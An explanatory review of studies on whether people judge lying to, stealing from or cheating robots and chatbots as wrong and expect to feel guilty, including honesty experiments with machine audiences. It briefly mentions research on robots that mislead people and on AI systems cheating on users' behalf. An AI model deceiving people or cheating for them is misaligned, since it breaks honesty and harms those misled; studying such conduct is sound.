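# Do people feel guilty about deceiving or mistreating robots? What surveys and experiments show

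## What does it mean to wrong a robot or feel guilty toward one?

Since the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people treat machines that talk, move or make decisions. Some of this research concerns mistreatment, which includes lying to a robot, cheating it, exploiting its cooperation, insulting it or damaging it. Researchers compare how people judge and feel about these acts when the target is a robot and when it is a human. Most of this work comes from moral psychology and human-robot interaction research.

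A person may judge that cheating a robot is wrong, feel guilty about doing it, or believe that it wrongs the robot, as stealing from a neighbour wrongs the neighbour. Each of these can occur without the others. For example, someone can condemn the vandalism of a delivery robot while thinking of the robot as mere equipment, and someone else can feel guilty after shouting at a voice assistant that they firmly believe feels nothing. Whether any robot has a mind is a separate question that studies of human reactions cannot settle.

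### Doing wrong and wronging someone

Philosophers distinguish between doing wrong and wronging somebody. Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, contrasts the judgement "X did wrong in doing A" with the judgement "X wronged Y by doing A". The second means that X owed it to Y not to do A, and that Y now has a complaint against X that a bystander lacks. Whoever wrongs another person presumably also does wrong, but a person can do wrong without wronging anyone. Thompson's example is a lie in reply to an unjustly intrusive question. The liar may be ashamed of lying, but the questioner had no claim to the truth and is, in Thompson's words, "the occasion, not the victim" of the lapse.

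A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and to which they owe something for its own sake. A moral agent is a being that can do wrong and be blamed for it. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Philosophers often call patienthood "moral status". *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake.

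Many reasons for treating a thing well are not for that thing's own sake. Kant argued against cruelty to animals on the ground that it could lead people to treat humans cruelly too. That may be a good reason to spare a dog, but it is for the sake of other people. Some virtue ethicists object to harming animals because a person of good character would not do it, and philosophers dispute whether that reason is for the animal's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also cautions that how wrong an act is is a poor guide to the status of whoever it is done to, which applies directly to research on robots. It might be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's child, even though the two children have the same status.

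### A student takes coins from a snack robot

A single rating can leave out a lot, as in this case from a survey in *Perceptions of people's dishonesty towards robots* (Petisca, Paiva and Esteves, 2020). A robot sells snacks and chocolates at a university and handles the payments on its own. It keeps the money in a small basket, which it leaves open for a moment. While it serves other customers, a student takes a handful of coins and walks off unnoticed.

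Suppose that a reader gives this act the highest possible mark for wrongness. The reader might have any of these in mind:

- The robot, which was doing its job when the student robbed it.
- The owner, since the coins belong to whoever runs the snack service.
- The other customers, who will pay higher prices or lose the service if the thefts go on.
- The student's own character. Someone who pockets money whenever no one is looking is turning into a thief, whoever or whatever holds the basket.

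Any of the four readings would justify the top mark, so an average close to the top is compatible with every respondent believing that the student wronged the robot, and with none of them believing it. Asking how dishonest the student was "towards" the robot makes clear that the robot was the target of the trick. But on Thompson's analysis, it still leaves open whether the student wronged the robot or only did something wrong in dealing with it.

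Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the case. If the owner has abandoned the robot and the coins are worthless tokens, the act no longer wrongs the owner or the customers, so any remaining disapproval concerns the robot or the student's character. Those two are harder to separate. Describing the robot as able to suffer should make people who see it as a victim disapprove more. But it could have the same effect on people who reason as Kant did about animals, because mistreating a more lifelike thing seems more like practice for mistreating people. The simplest solution is to ask respondents directly whom the act wrongs.

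### Guilt and the feelings close to it

Guilt is the bad feeling of having done wrong to someone, usually with an urge to make amends. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, trace it to the judgement that one is responsible for something harmful. They trace shame to a judgement of inadequacy, the gap between the person one is and the person one would like to be. A soldier who runs from battle can feel guilt when dwelling on responsibility for the desertion, and shame when dwelling on not being brave. Ent and Baumeister (2016), in *The Functions of Guilt*, make a more common distinction, that guilt is about a specific act and shame is about oneself as a whole. Miceli and Castelfranchi object that a person can feel guilty for being selfish, which is a trait.

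On either account, the student with the coins could be ashamed of petty theft without feeling guilty toward anyone. Fear of being caught requires no self-criticism, so a student who worries only about a security camera feels neither guilt nor shame.

Regret is the hardest of these to separate from guilt, since people use the words almost interchangeably when they have hurt someone. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version, they trip over the shoes and break a foot; in the other, their mother does. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.3 when they hurt themselves and 7.8 when their mother got hurt. Average regret was 6.3 and 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that guilt depends more than regret does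 on harm to others. But average guilt was above 5 even when people had injured only themselves, so a middling guilt score for cheating a robot is weak evidence that the respondent has a victim in mind.

The urge to make amends may be a better sign of guilt. In a follow-up scenario, a thief takes an unlocked bicycle that belongs either to the respondent or to the respondent's mother. The wish to apologise differed more between the two versions than any other reaction Zeelenberg and Breugelmans measured, scoring 2.0 for one's own bicycle and 4.6 for the mother's on a scale from 0 to 5. Similarly, it would help to know whether a person who has cheated a robot wants to apologise, and whether to the robot or to its owner.

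Low guilt is also ambiguous, because people may report little guilt toward a robot partly because they have no relationship with it. Ent and Baumeister regard guilt as an emotion that protects relationships. They describe a collection of over 100 written accounts of one person making another feel guilty. In 93% of them the two people were close, and only one account involved guilt toward a stranger. The 93% figure probably overstates the pattern, since people deliberately induce guilt mostly in friends and family. The fair comparison for the snack robot is an unfamiliar human cashier, because people would be expected to feel more guilt toward a sibling or friend.

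Surveys about robots often measure anticipated guilt, which is the guilt a person expects to feel if they do something. This can differ from the guilt they actually feel. In an unpublished study that Ent and Baumeister summarise, participants overestimated how guilty they would feel about missing their personal goals. That finding doesn't show how well people predict their feelings about cheating a machine, but it is a reason to treat anticipated and experienced guilt as separate measures.

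### Seeing a mind in a machine

Whether people think a robot can be a victim seems to depend on what sort of mind they see in it. Psychologists use the term mind perception for people's judgements about another entity's mental life, whether or not it has any. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) established the framework for this research with an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents saw the characters in pairs and judged which had more of some capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Gray and colleagues collected 2,399 completed surveys covering 18 capacities, then used factor analysis to look for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together.

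The responses formed two clusters, perceived experience and perceived agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency is the capacity to think and act on purpose, including self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. Something can rate high on one and low on the other. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience, for example. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) write that people usually see machines as middling in agency and low in experience.

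Gray and colleagues also asked moral questions about the same characters. People thought characters with more perceived agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). They were more reluctant to harm characters with more perceived experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). The researchers concluded that people link agency to being a moral agent and experience to being a moral patient. The link between experience and being a moral patient makes sense because things can go well or badly for a being that feels pain, so we can owe it something, whereas scratching a car doesn't make things go badly for the car. Some philosophical accounts also give weight to autonomy.

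The evidence for the link is limited, given how influential it has been. The correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of which was a robot. Respondents knew that robot only from a photo and a few lines of text, which *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reproduces. The harm question, "which one would it be more painful for you to harm?", concerns the respondent's own distress, which is closer to anticipated guilt than to a belief that the character has grounds for complaint.

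Anthropomorphism means seeing human traits in something that is not human, or designing it so that people will. People may react socially to machines without it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers out of habit, without believing that the machine has feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, failed to reproduce one of the founding experiments and suspects that the habit lasts only while a technology is new.

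A social reaction to a machine can be real and still be directed at a human. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people using a computer respond to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer behind it. Similarly, people who feel guilty about mistreating a robot may feel guilty toward the robot or toward a human behind it.

### Five kinds of evidence

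Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which people read or watch a described case and rate it without acting themselves. Vignettes let researchers control what varies between cases. Zhang and colleagues, for example, changed a few words in the description of a machine named Alice to see which ones affected how people judged its actions. More perceived agency brought judgements of Alice closer to judgements of a human, while more perceived experience made no robust difference. Because Alice was always the one acting, these results bear on robots as moral agents and don't show what would make people see a robot as a victim. The weakness of vignettes is that respondents have nothing at stake. They can condemn theft without giving anything up, they may give the answer that makes them look decent, and each of them has to imagine what the robot is like.

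Some experiments test honesty with games for money. In a common design, which Petisca and colleagues describe, a player rolls a die in private and wins a reward for reporting a 4, 5 or 6. Honest players would report a win about half the time. If 70 out of 100 players report one, roughly 20 of the 50 or so who lost must have lied, though nobody can tell which 20. The method detects real lying in a group but not the motives for it, and when the partner is a machine, it is often unclear who loses the money. A player may cheat the computer believing that the experimenter bears the loss, or that no one does. The experimenter has to ask separately whether the player felt guilty.

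Tasks of this kind also come from research on pairs of humans, and they may not measure the same thing when one partner is a robot. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports an attempt to use a test of social mindfulness, meaning everyday consideration for what another person might want, with robots. Participants did not show robots the same consideration as humans, even after the researchers had adapted the setting and materials. A low score could mean that people care less about robots, or equally that they see little sense in leaving a robot a choice of objects.

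In staged encounters, researchers put a person in a room with a physical robot and record what the person does when, for instance, the robot begs to stay switched on. These experiments come closest to real mistreatment, which makes them slow, expensive and usually small. A participant who refuses to strike a robot may be moved by pity, but may also be thinking about the price of the equipment or the experimenter watching. Behavior in a single first meeting may also reflect the robot's novelty, which fades. Heyselaar cites work in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but that advantage had shrunk after three weeks.

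Skin conductance, heart rate and brain scans can show a reaction before the person has had time to think of a socially acceptable answer. But these measures rarely identify a specific emotion. Palms sweat more in response to surprise, disgust and loud noises as well as sympathy, and brain regions that respond to another's pain also respond to many other things. People also flinch at films whose characters they know are fictional. A measurable response to a robot's apparent suffering is good evidence that the scene moved the viewer, but poor evidence of guilt, since the viewer has usually done nothing to the robot.

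Of these methods, only population surveys can show how common a belief is in a country, and only if the sample resembles the population. A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Gray and colleagues had thousands of completed surveys, but they recruited through links on psychology websites, and 64% of their respondents were women and 78% were white. Even with a representative sample, the answers can be ambiguous. People may say yes to "Should the law protect robots from abuse?" because they think a robot can be a victim, or because they worry about property or about children learning cruelty. Many respondents will also be considering the question for the first time, and one may picture a vacuum cleaner while another pictures an android from a film.

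## Do people think deceiving a robot is as wrong as deceiving a person?

The 164 people surveyed by Petisca and colleagues thought lying to a robot, or stealing from one, was almost as dishonest as doing the same to a human. Yet they expected to feel less guilty about deceiving a robot than about deceiving a stranger. The researchers concluded that people know it is wrong to cheat a robot but would feel little guilt about it. This may be right, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than the averages suggest, because the questions about guilt and dishonesty differed in several ways.

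### Five cases of theft and lying

The theft of coins from a snack robot is one of five scenarios in the survey. In the others, a taxpayer reports false figures to pay less, a driver who caused a crash while texting blames the other driver, a hospital patient lies to jump the queue, and some children send a firefighting water truck the wrong way for fun. The target of the trick is a human worker, an autonomous robot that does the job unaided, or a non-autonomous robot that needs a human to operate it or check its work. Each respondent read one version of each scenario and rated how dishonest the act was towards the worker or robot, from 1 ("not dishonest") to 6 ("very dishonest"). These were the average ratings:

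| Scenario | Human | Autonomous robot | Non-autonomous robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing coins from a snack seller | 5.71 | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Underreporting taxes | 4.16 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Giving the police a false account of a crash | 5.04 | 4.87 | 4.91 |
| Jumping a hospital queue | 4.64 | 4.28 | 4.49 |
| Sending a fire truck the wrong way | 5.71 | 5.44 | 5.22 |

In the study by Petisca and colleagues, ratings across the five scenarios averaged 5.05 when the target was a human, 4.94 when it was an autonomous robot and 4.90 when it was a non-autonomous robot. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that ratings would be lower for robots than for humans in every scenario, and lower for the non-autonomous robot than for the autonomous one. Ratings varied much more with the act than with its target. When the target was human, they ranged from 4.16 for the tax lie to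 5.71 for the stolen coins and the misdirected truck.

Three scenarios did show statistically significant differences. Respondents thought it more dishonest to steal coins from a human seller than from either robot, and more dishonest to mislead a human in the fire truck than a non-autonomous robot. But they rated lying about taxes to the autonomous robot as more dishonest than lying to the human clerk. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that it reflects "peculiar ideas about paying taxes". It may also be due to chance. Five tests at the usual threshold have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive, even if there are no real differences. After the standard correction for this, only the coin theft difference remains significant.

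The survey can't rule out a difference in the police and hospital scenarios. With roughly 55 respondents per version, it would miss a true difference of half a point about half the time.

The ratings also measure dishonesty, which isn't quite the same as wrongness. Lying to keep a surprise party secret is dishonest, but few people would call it wrong. In these scenarios the two probably go together, since there is no good excuse for framing another driver.

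### Guilt toward a brother, the government and a robot

After the scenarios, the same respondents rated how guilty they would feel if they were dishonest toward six people or things, from 1 ("almost no guilt") to 6 ("a lot of guilt"). The average rating was 5.57 for a brother, 5.56 for a friend, 4.55 for the university, 4.09 for a stranger, 3.93 for the government and 3.14 for a robot.

Petisca and colleagues call the figure for robots, 3.14, "low". It is the lowest of the six, and with 164 respondents, the gap between robots and the government is too large to put down to chance. But it is only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, and less than a point below the figures for the government and a stranger. The drop from a brother to a stranger is bigger than the drop from a stranger to a robot. On average, respondents expected to feel less guilt toward a robot than toward a human they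 didn't know. However, their answers about robots were spread almost as widely as if they had been picked at random, so many respondents must have expected to feel quite guilty.

Respondents expected to feel guiltier about deceiving the university or the government than about deceiving the robot, though neither institution has feelings. They may have been thinking of the people who study at a university or pay for public services. They may also have felt that they owed honesty to an institution they belonged to, since the researchers recruited them at a university. Either way, robots' lack of feelings can't fully explain why people would feel less guilty about deceiving them.

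### Why respondents expected people to cheat robots

The survey ended with an open question about whether people would be dishonest with robots in the future, and why. Nine respondents thought they would not be, and another 13 gave no clear position or reason. Petisca sorted the other 142 answers into five categories, with some answers falling into more than one:

- **Lack of capabilities.** The robot can't tell that someone is cheating it, or it has no feelings.
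- **Lack of "presence".** People see a robot as an object, or don't take it as seriously as a human.
- **Human nature.** People are dishonest whenever they have the chance.
- **Lack of consequences.** Nobody will catch the cheat, or the cheat won't feel guilty or responsible.
- **Other reasons**, such as resentment of robots that take people's jobs.

Participants most often cited the robot's lack of capabilities and presence, followed by human nature. Of the reasons given, 54% concerned the robot, 40% concerned people and 6% were of other kinds. A second coder, who didn't know the purpose of the study, independently sorted 57% of the answers. The coders' agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for free-text answers.

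Petisca and colleagues suggest that these reasons may also explain the lower guilt toward robots. But respondents were explaining what other people would do, and a reason to expect cheating isn't necessarily a reason to feel less guilty about it. The categories also group reasons that bear on guilt very differently. "Lack of capabilities" covers both a robot's inability to detect a lie, which makes cheating safe, and its inability to feel, which makes cheating seem harmless. Research on mind perception treats these separately, as a lack of perceived agency and a lack of perceived experience. Similarly, "lack of consequences" groups people who fear no punishment with people who would feel no remorse. If most of the answers were about getting away with it, they explain why people might cheat robots but are weak evidence about guilt.

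### Is the gap between dishonesty and guilt real?

The same person might, for several reasons, give a robot scenario a 5 for dishonesty and "a robot" a 3 for guilt without believing that cheating a robot is wrong but nothing to feel bad about.

The scenarios describe a specific act by a specific person, but the guilt question doesn't specify the act or the robot's role. When asked about being dishonest toward a robot, someone who has just condemned children for misdirecting a fire truck may picture something far more trivial, such as fibbing to a toy.

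People also stand to lose in every scenario. The false police report harms an innocent driver, the queue-jumper keeps other patients waiting, and the misdirected truck could kill people. The guilt list has separate entries for the university and the government. A respondent who thinks the coin thief wronged the university can therefore, without contradiction, rate the theft as very dishonest and expect to feel guilty toward the university but feel little guilt toward the robot.

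The format may also have widened the gap. Respondents rated the robot on the same list as a brother and a friend, which may have led them to rank the six and put the robot near the bottom. In the scenarios, nobody compared a human and a robot in the same situation, so people who read only about a robot seller may have judged the theft by the standard of thefts in general.

A fairer test would use the same scenarios but ask one group about guilt toward humans and another about guilt toward robots. Petisca did this in two online surveys of 309 and 311 Americans for her doctoral thesis, *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (2020). She dropped the fire truck scenario and added thefts from a newspaper stand and from a stand selling paper bags. The person tempted to steal or lie was alone or with a human, a neutral robot or a "caring" robot, which might smile at customers and wish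 them a good day. Respondents then rated how guilty they would feel about being dishonest to whoever was in the scenario.

The gap almost disappeared, with average guilt at 4.53 for the human and 4.37 for each of the robots. That is a difference of 0.16, compared with 0.95 between a stranger and a robot in the student survey. The highest average, 4.72, came from the version in which the person was alone, with nobody to deceive. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. Petisca suspects that respondents judged whether the act was right or wrong and ignored whom it affected. The high rating for being alone supports this explanation, which could also apply to the dishonesty ratings in the student survey.

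### What people expect of themselves and of others

Respondents in the thesis's two surveys also rated, from 1 to 6, how likely the dishonest act was. One sample predicted what people in general would do, and the other predicted their own behavior. Ratings for people in general averaged 3.8 when a human was present, 3.9 with the caring robot and 4.1 with the neutral robot. Respondents' ratings for themselves were lower in all three cases, at 3.4, 3.6 and 3.3 respectively.

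Petisca found no significant difference between humans and robots in either sample. In all six scenarios, respondents predicted that other people would be most dishonest with the neutral robot, which may indicate a small effect. But the same respondents rated all six scenarios, so this is weaker evidence than six separate results would be. Making the robot more caring had no clear effect.

Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly, even though Petisca excluded anyone who failed more than two of eight attention checks. On average, respondents rated their own honesty at 5.06 out of 6, yet put their chances of stealing or lying close to the middle of the scale. Those who scored higher on a test of wanting to look good reported being slightly more likely to cheat, the opposite of what one would expect.

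The results on attitudes to robots are also odd. Respondents who disliked the idea of interacting with robots were much more likely to say that they would cheat (a correlation of 0.72), but those with negative attitudes toward emotional interactions with robots were less likely to say so (−0.59). Petisca takes the stronger correlation as a reason to educate people about robots. A more mundane explanation is that some people ticked high numbers whatever the question. That could produce both correlations, because the scale for emotional interactions includes reverse-scored items, on which agreement counts as a *positive* attitude. It would also hide any real difference between answers about humans and answers about robots. The thesis therefore gives a reason to doubt the large guilt gap among students, but it doesn't show that there is no gap.

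### Lies without a human loser

Cases in which only the robot could be wronged would help answer this question. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, came closer to such cases than Petisca and colleagues did. They asked 147 online workers to imagine searching a building for earthquake survivors with one teammate. Some had a human teammate and some a robot, while a third group judged a robot that misled its human teammate. Participants said whether they agreed that it was "fine" to mislead the teammate in various ways for the good of the search. This wording is closer to a question about wrongness than a rating of dishonesty is.

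In one case, the participant takes a roundabout route because of rubble in several places, but gives the teammate a simpler, false explanation because the true one would take too long. About 60% approved of this white lie when the teammate was a robot, and approval was lower when the teammate was human. In another case, the participant blocks the teammate's path, forcing the teammate to take a longer route and open a locked door that the participant needs to get through. Again, about 60% approved of doing this to a robot, while people with a human teammate were ambivalent. But when the lie was that an area had already been searched, opinion split into two camps whether the teammate was a robot or a human.

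The researchers also asked whether the white lie would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out afterwards. People became less approving when the teammate was human but still approved when it was a robot. This makes sense if people dislike lying partly because the person deceived will feel betrayed. People judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, which suggests that their judgments depended on who received the false information, not who gave it.

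Across all the questions combined, approval was about 10 percentage points higher when the teammate was a robot. That is a modest difference between groups of about 50 people, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati report percentages without detailed statistical tests. Some of the difference may arise because people care less about what anyone tells a robot, whether or not it is a lie. When participants were asked about giving an explanation that was true but had played no part in their planning, approval was about 20 points higher if the listener was a robot. Even so, the results suggest that ratings in the student survey were nearly equal partly because people lost out in its scenarios. When a lie helps the search and disadvantages only the teammate, people seem more relaxed about telling it to a robot.

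People may lie to a robot out of kindness. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues had 21 people make an omelette with three versions of a robot assistant. The version that could speak dropped an egg, apologised with a sad expression, and asked at the end whether it had got the job. Participants could answer only "yes" or "no", and at least nine seemed unsure what to say. One thought "no" was the appropriate answer but "felt really bad saying it", because the robot had been trying to do its job. Another said "yes" and then chose a different version in the questionnaire.

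Hamacher and colleagues conclude that people may lie to avoid hurting a robot's feelings, though they can't tell whether the aim was to spare the robot or to avoid an awkward moment. The evidence of actual lying is thin. It comes mainly from one person, who first answered "maybe", which the speech recognition system didn't understand. Discomfort about telling the robot an unwelcome truth was more common. A general question about being "dishonest towards a robot" would group this sort of lie with theft and fraud.

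### Later evidence

Few surveys since 2020 have asked people to judge a lie told to a robot or chatbot. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) and *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* belong to a larger literature on how people judge robots that lie to people. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) is more relevant because it explored how people imagine moral and immoral treatment of robots, including unfairness and betrayal. Participants could readily describe ways in which robots might suffer at human hands. People can therefore imagine a robot as a victim when a researcher asks them to, but the study doesn't show how many would do so unprompted, or how they would compare a lie to a robot with a lie to a human.

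Chatbots make the question more practical. Dominic Wilkinson, a medical ethicist at Oxford, asks whether lying to a chatbot is as wrong as lying to a person, giving the example of a chatbot that manages a waiting list. A patient who exaggerates their symptoms to move up the list takes a place from someone sicker, whether they are talking to a nurse or a chatbot.

Opinion may also have changed since the student survey. Its respondents, who were 22 on average, were imagining humanoid robots at a time when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. One of their most common reasons for expecting dishonesty toward robots was that robots lack abilities, such as noticing a lie. People who are used to chatbots that can point out a contradiction may be less likely to give that reason, though they could still believe that chatbots have no feelings to hurt.

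## Do people lie and cheat more when they face a machine?

In surveys, people rate cheating a robot almost as dishonest as cheating a human. But when they can earn money by lying, they often lie more to a machine than to a person. In one experiment, students who reported their results on an online form cheated about three times as much as those who reported to a person by phone. Other experiments have found smaller differences or none. Most of these experiments changed only whether people lied to a human or a machine, and the researchers lost the money either way. The results therefore show how people behave when they report to a machine, which may differ from how they feel about making a machine the victim.

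### Measuring lies that nobody can prove

In most of these experiments, participants privately roll a die or toss a coin and report the result. Researchers estimate how much people lied from how far the reported wins exceed chance, but they don't know who lied.

Suppose 100 people each toss a coin ten times and earn money for every toss they report as a win. Honest players would report about 500 wins in 1,000 tosses, but these players report 600. They must have reported about 100 of their roughly 500 losing tosses as wins, which is a cheating rate of 20%. More generally, if *p* is the share of tosses that players report as wins, and *m* is the probability that they report a losing toss as a win, then *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1. Here, that gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The formula assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss.

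The 20% is a share of losing tosses, not of players. One player in five might lie about every loss, or every player might lie about one loss in five. Individual scores help distinguish the two. In the first case, about 20 of the 100 players would report ten wins out of ten, while in the second, probably one or none would.

### Reporting to a person, a form or a recorded voice

Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used this method with 468 students in Zurich in 2013 and 2014. The students tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each win they reported. Some reported to an experimenter over Skype, either by voice or in a text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. In every group, the experimenters knew the students' names and promised not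 to ask about the results.

| How students reported | Students | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice call with an experimenter | 152 | 7.6% |
| Text chat with an experimenter | 86 | 11.8% |
| Automated voice system | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

The researchers ran the call and the form in both years and got almost identical results. Whether students spoke or typed made little difference. The recorded voice also didn't make them clearly more honest than the form did, so Cohn and colleagues concluded that honesty depends on the presence of a human and that giving a machine human features doesn't make people more honest. The first conclusion has better support than the second, because a recording that reads out prompts is only slightly humanlike. People may treat a chatbot that can hold a conversation differently.

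The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only 69 students used the automated system, so the true cheating rate with that system could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 29%. Two earlier studies that Cohn and colleagues cite found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, but both changed whether people used voice or text as well as whether a human was present.

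Students also told different sorts of lies to humans and machines. If everyone were honest, 5.5% of students would report eight or more wins. Of those who reported to a human, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Scores of six or seven, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Students who lied to a human seem to have kept their lies small, even though nobody could have punished them for bigger ones.

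Cohn and colleagues attribute this to people's desire to look honest. In a separate survey, they asked 156 online workers to imagine taking part in the experiment. The workers expected to care much less about what the experimenter thought of them if they reported to the automated system. Fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation, since students who disliked taking risks did not cheat significantly less than others.

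On average, the same workers guessed that the students had reported 5.9 wins in the voice call and 7.3 with the automated system. The real figures were about 5.4 and 6.0, so the workers were right that people cheat more with a machine but overestimated the difference. The Americans surveyed for Petisca's thesis, however, predicted no clear difference between humans and robots. This may be because each of them read about only one kind of partner, while the online workers considered both a human and a machine and could win a bonus for accuracy.

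### Cheaters prefer the machine

In a second experiment, Cohn and colleagues tested whether people who want to cheat seek out machines. First, 380 new students tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on an online form. They then tossed it ten more times and chose whether to report these results on a form or in a call with the experimenter.

About half chose each option, but students who reported more wins in the first round were more likely to choose the form. The chance of choosing it rose by about 6 percentage points for each reported win above five. Some high scorers must have been honest and lucky, which should have weakened the pattern, so actual cheaters probably preferred the form more strongly than that figure suggests.

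Cohn and colleagues suggest that companies could use this to decide which claims to audit, since a customer who avoids the phone line is slightly more suspect. It also makes honesty online and by phone harder to compare outside the laboratory. If an insurer receives more false claims through its website than through its call centre, the website may be making people less honest or attracting people who were going to lie anyway.

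Some callers cheated too. Among the 88 students who reported their second set of tosses, those who had chosen the call claimed wins on 59.7% of tosses, a cheating rate of about 19%. The rate was about 32% among those who had chosen the form. The researchers advise caution about these figures because the groups were small and some invited students didn't turn up.

### The machine hears the lie but loses nothing

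Every false win in Zurich cost the researchers two francs, whether the student reported it to a person or a form. If the lie wronged anyone, it wronged the researchers in every group, and the groups differed only in who or what received the report. This is a good way to test whether people lie more when no human is listening, but it can't show whether they care less about cheating a machine than about cheating a human, because no machine lost anything. A student who lied to the automated voice might have felt guilty toward the experimenters or not felt guilty at all. The survey of online workers asked how much they cared about the experimenter's opinion, which isn't the same as guilt, since people can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever suspect.

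People in all four groups may also have cheated more because it was unclear who the victim was. In her thesis, Petisca cites research in which people acting on intuition lied more when the lie harmed something abstract, such as a laboratory's budget, but not when it harmed a specific person.

To test whether people mind cheating a machine less than cheating a person, researchers would have to keep the audience the same and vary who loses. This is hard because a machine has no use for money, and people may assume that its losses fall on its owner. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, links getting an AI system to cheat on one's behalf to much higher rates of dishonesty. That is a different act, because the machine is the means of cheating someone else.

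### Lying to a chatbot

In *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024), people reported the result of a private random draw to either a chatbot or a human, and their payment depended on what they reported. The experiment also varied how strongly the chatbot or human signalled agency. Signs of agency made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. When these signs were present, people were consistently more honest with a human than with a chatbot.

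This fits the Zurich results. But Biener and Waeber also found, to their surprise, that people who used a standard online form were as honest as people who chatted with a human. In Zurich, students who used a form cheated about twice as much as those in the text chat. Biener and Waeber's result is a problem for the idea that people cheat simply because no human is present, since no human is present when people fill in a form either.

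Perhaps people associate forms with official business and expect to fill them in truthfully, while a chatbot reminds them that they are talking to something whose opinion doesn't matter to them. But neither experiment tested this explanation, and the results may conflict for another reason, such as differences in how the forms were worded or in who took part.

### When the machine can check

Lying carried no risk in these experiments. But tax authorities and insurers increasingly use software to look for false claims, which might deter people who would readily lie on a form that doesn't check their answers. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025) tested this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and privately entered the number on a computer. In each session, one randomly chosen student won €15 times the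 number they had reported, subject to an audit by an experimenter or an algorithm.

Unlike the coin-toss experiments, this one let the researchers identify individual liars. The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards had the number 2 on them. The researchers counted the leftover cards after each session and confirmed that nobody had drawn anything higher than a 2, so anyone who reported a higher number had lied.

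The audit made lying risky but still profitable on average. A winner who drew a 2 and said so would receive €30. A winner who drew a 2 but reported a 6 faced a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-in-three chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. This liar therefore had a 60% chance of receiving €90 and a 40% chance of receiving €15, for an average of €60.

Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check their card and whether to reduce the prize. Among students who knew the rules, 48% lied when the auditor was human and 49% when it was a machine, and the average size of their lies was similar. Among those who did not, 40% lied when the auditor was human and 58% when it was a machine, but with groups of about 40, this difference could easily be due to chance.

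The size of the lies differed more clearly. Of the 38 students who faced a machine with undisclosed rules, 18 lied by claiming a 6, the biggest lie available, and only four told a smaller lie. Among the liars who faced a human with undisclosed rules, about half claimed a 6 and the rest told a smaller lie. But this compares 22 liars with 17, and the result is only just statistically significant.

Protte and Djawadi suggest that students who knew the rules weighed the odds, which were the same for both auditors. When students couldn't calculate the odds, concern about looking dishonest to a human may have mattered more. If so, the difference between lying to humans and to machines disappears only when people understand how the machine checks claims. The experiment may also have understated the difference, because an experimenter brought the cards to every student and was responsible for comparing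 the winner's card with the report, even when the auditor was a machine. Students in all groups could therefore expect a human to find out that they had lied.

### A robot in the room

A robot that sits next to a player and watches might deter cheating, as a human witness would. Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, found that people cheated more when alone than when with either a researcher or a robot that looked around at random. But Petisca, Esteves and Paiva (2019), in *Cheating with robots*, describe a study in a natural setting in which people stole more snacks from a table watched by a robot, or by nobody, than from one watched by a human.

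In their own experiment, Petisca, Esteves and Paiva had 72 people at a Portuguese university roll a virtual die 20 times. Before each roll, players had to guess silently whether the top or bottom face would have the higher number, and they reported their guess only after seeing the result. A total of 75 points earned them €5. Some played alone, and some played with a silent robotic head that followed them with its gaze. For a third group, the head also gave instructions, told players when they were halfway through and announced their score.

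Players reported correct guesses 59% of the time when alone, 53% with the silent robot and 58% with the talking robot. Since honest players would be right about half the time, these figures imply cheating rates of about 18%, 6% and 16%. The share of correct guesses reported was significantly above chance when players were alone or with the talking robot, but not with the silent robot. The researchers concluded that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not.

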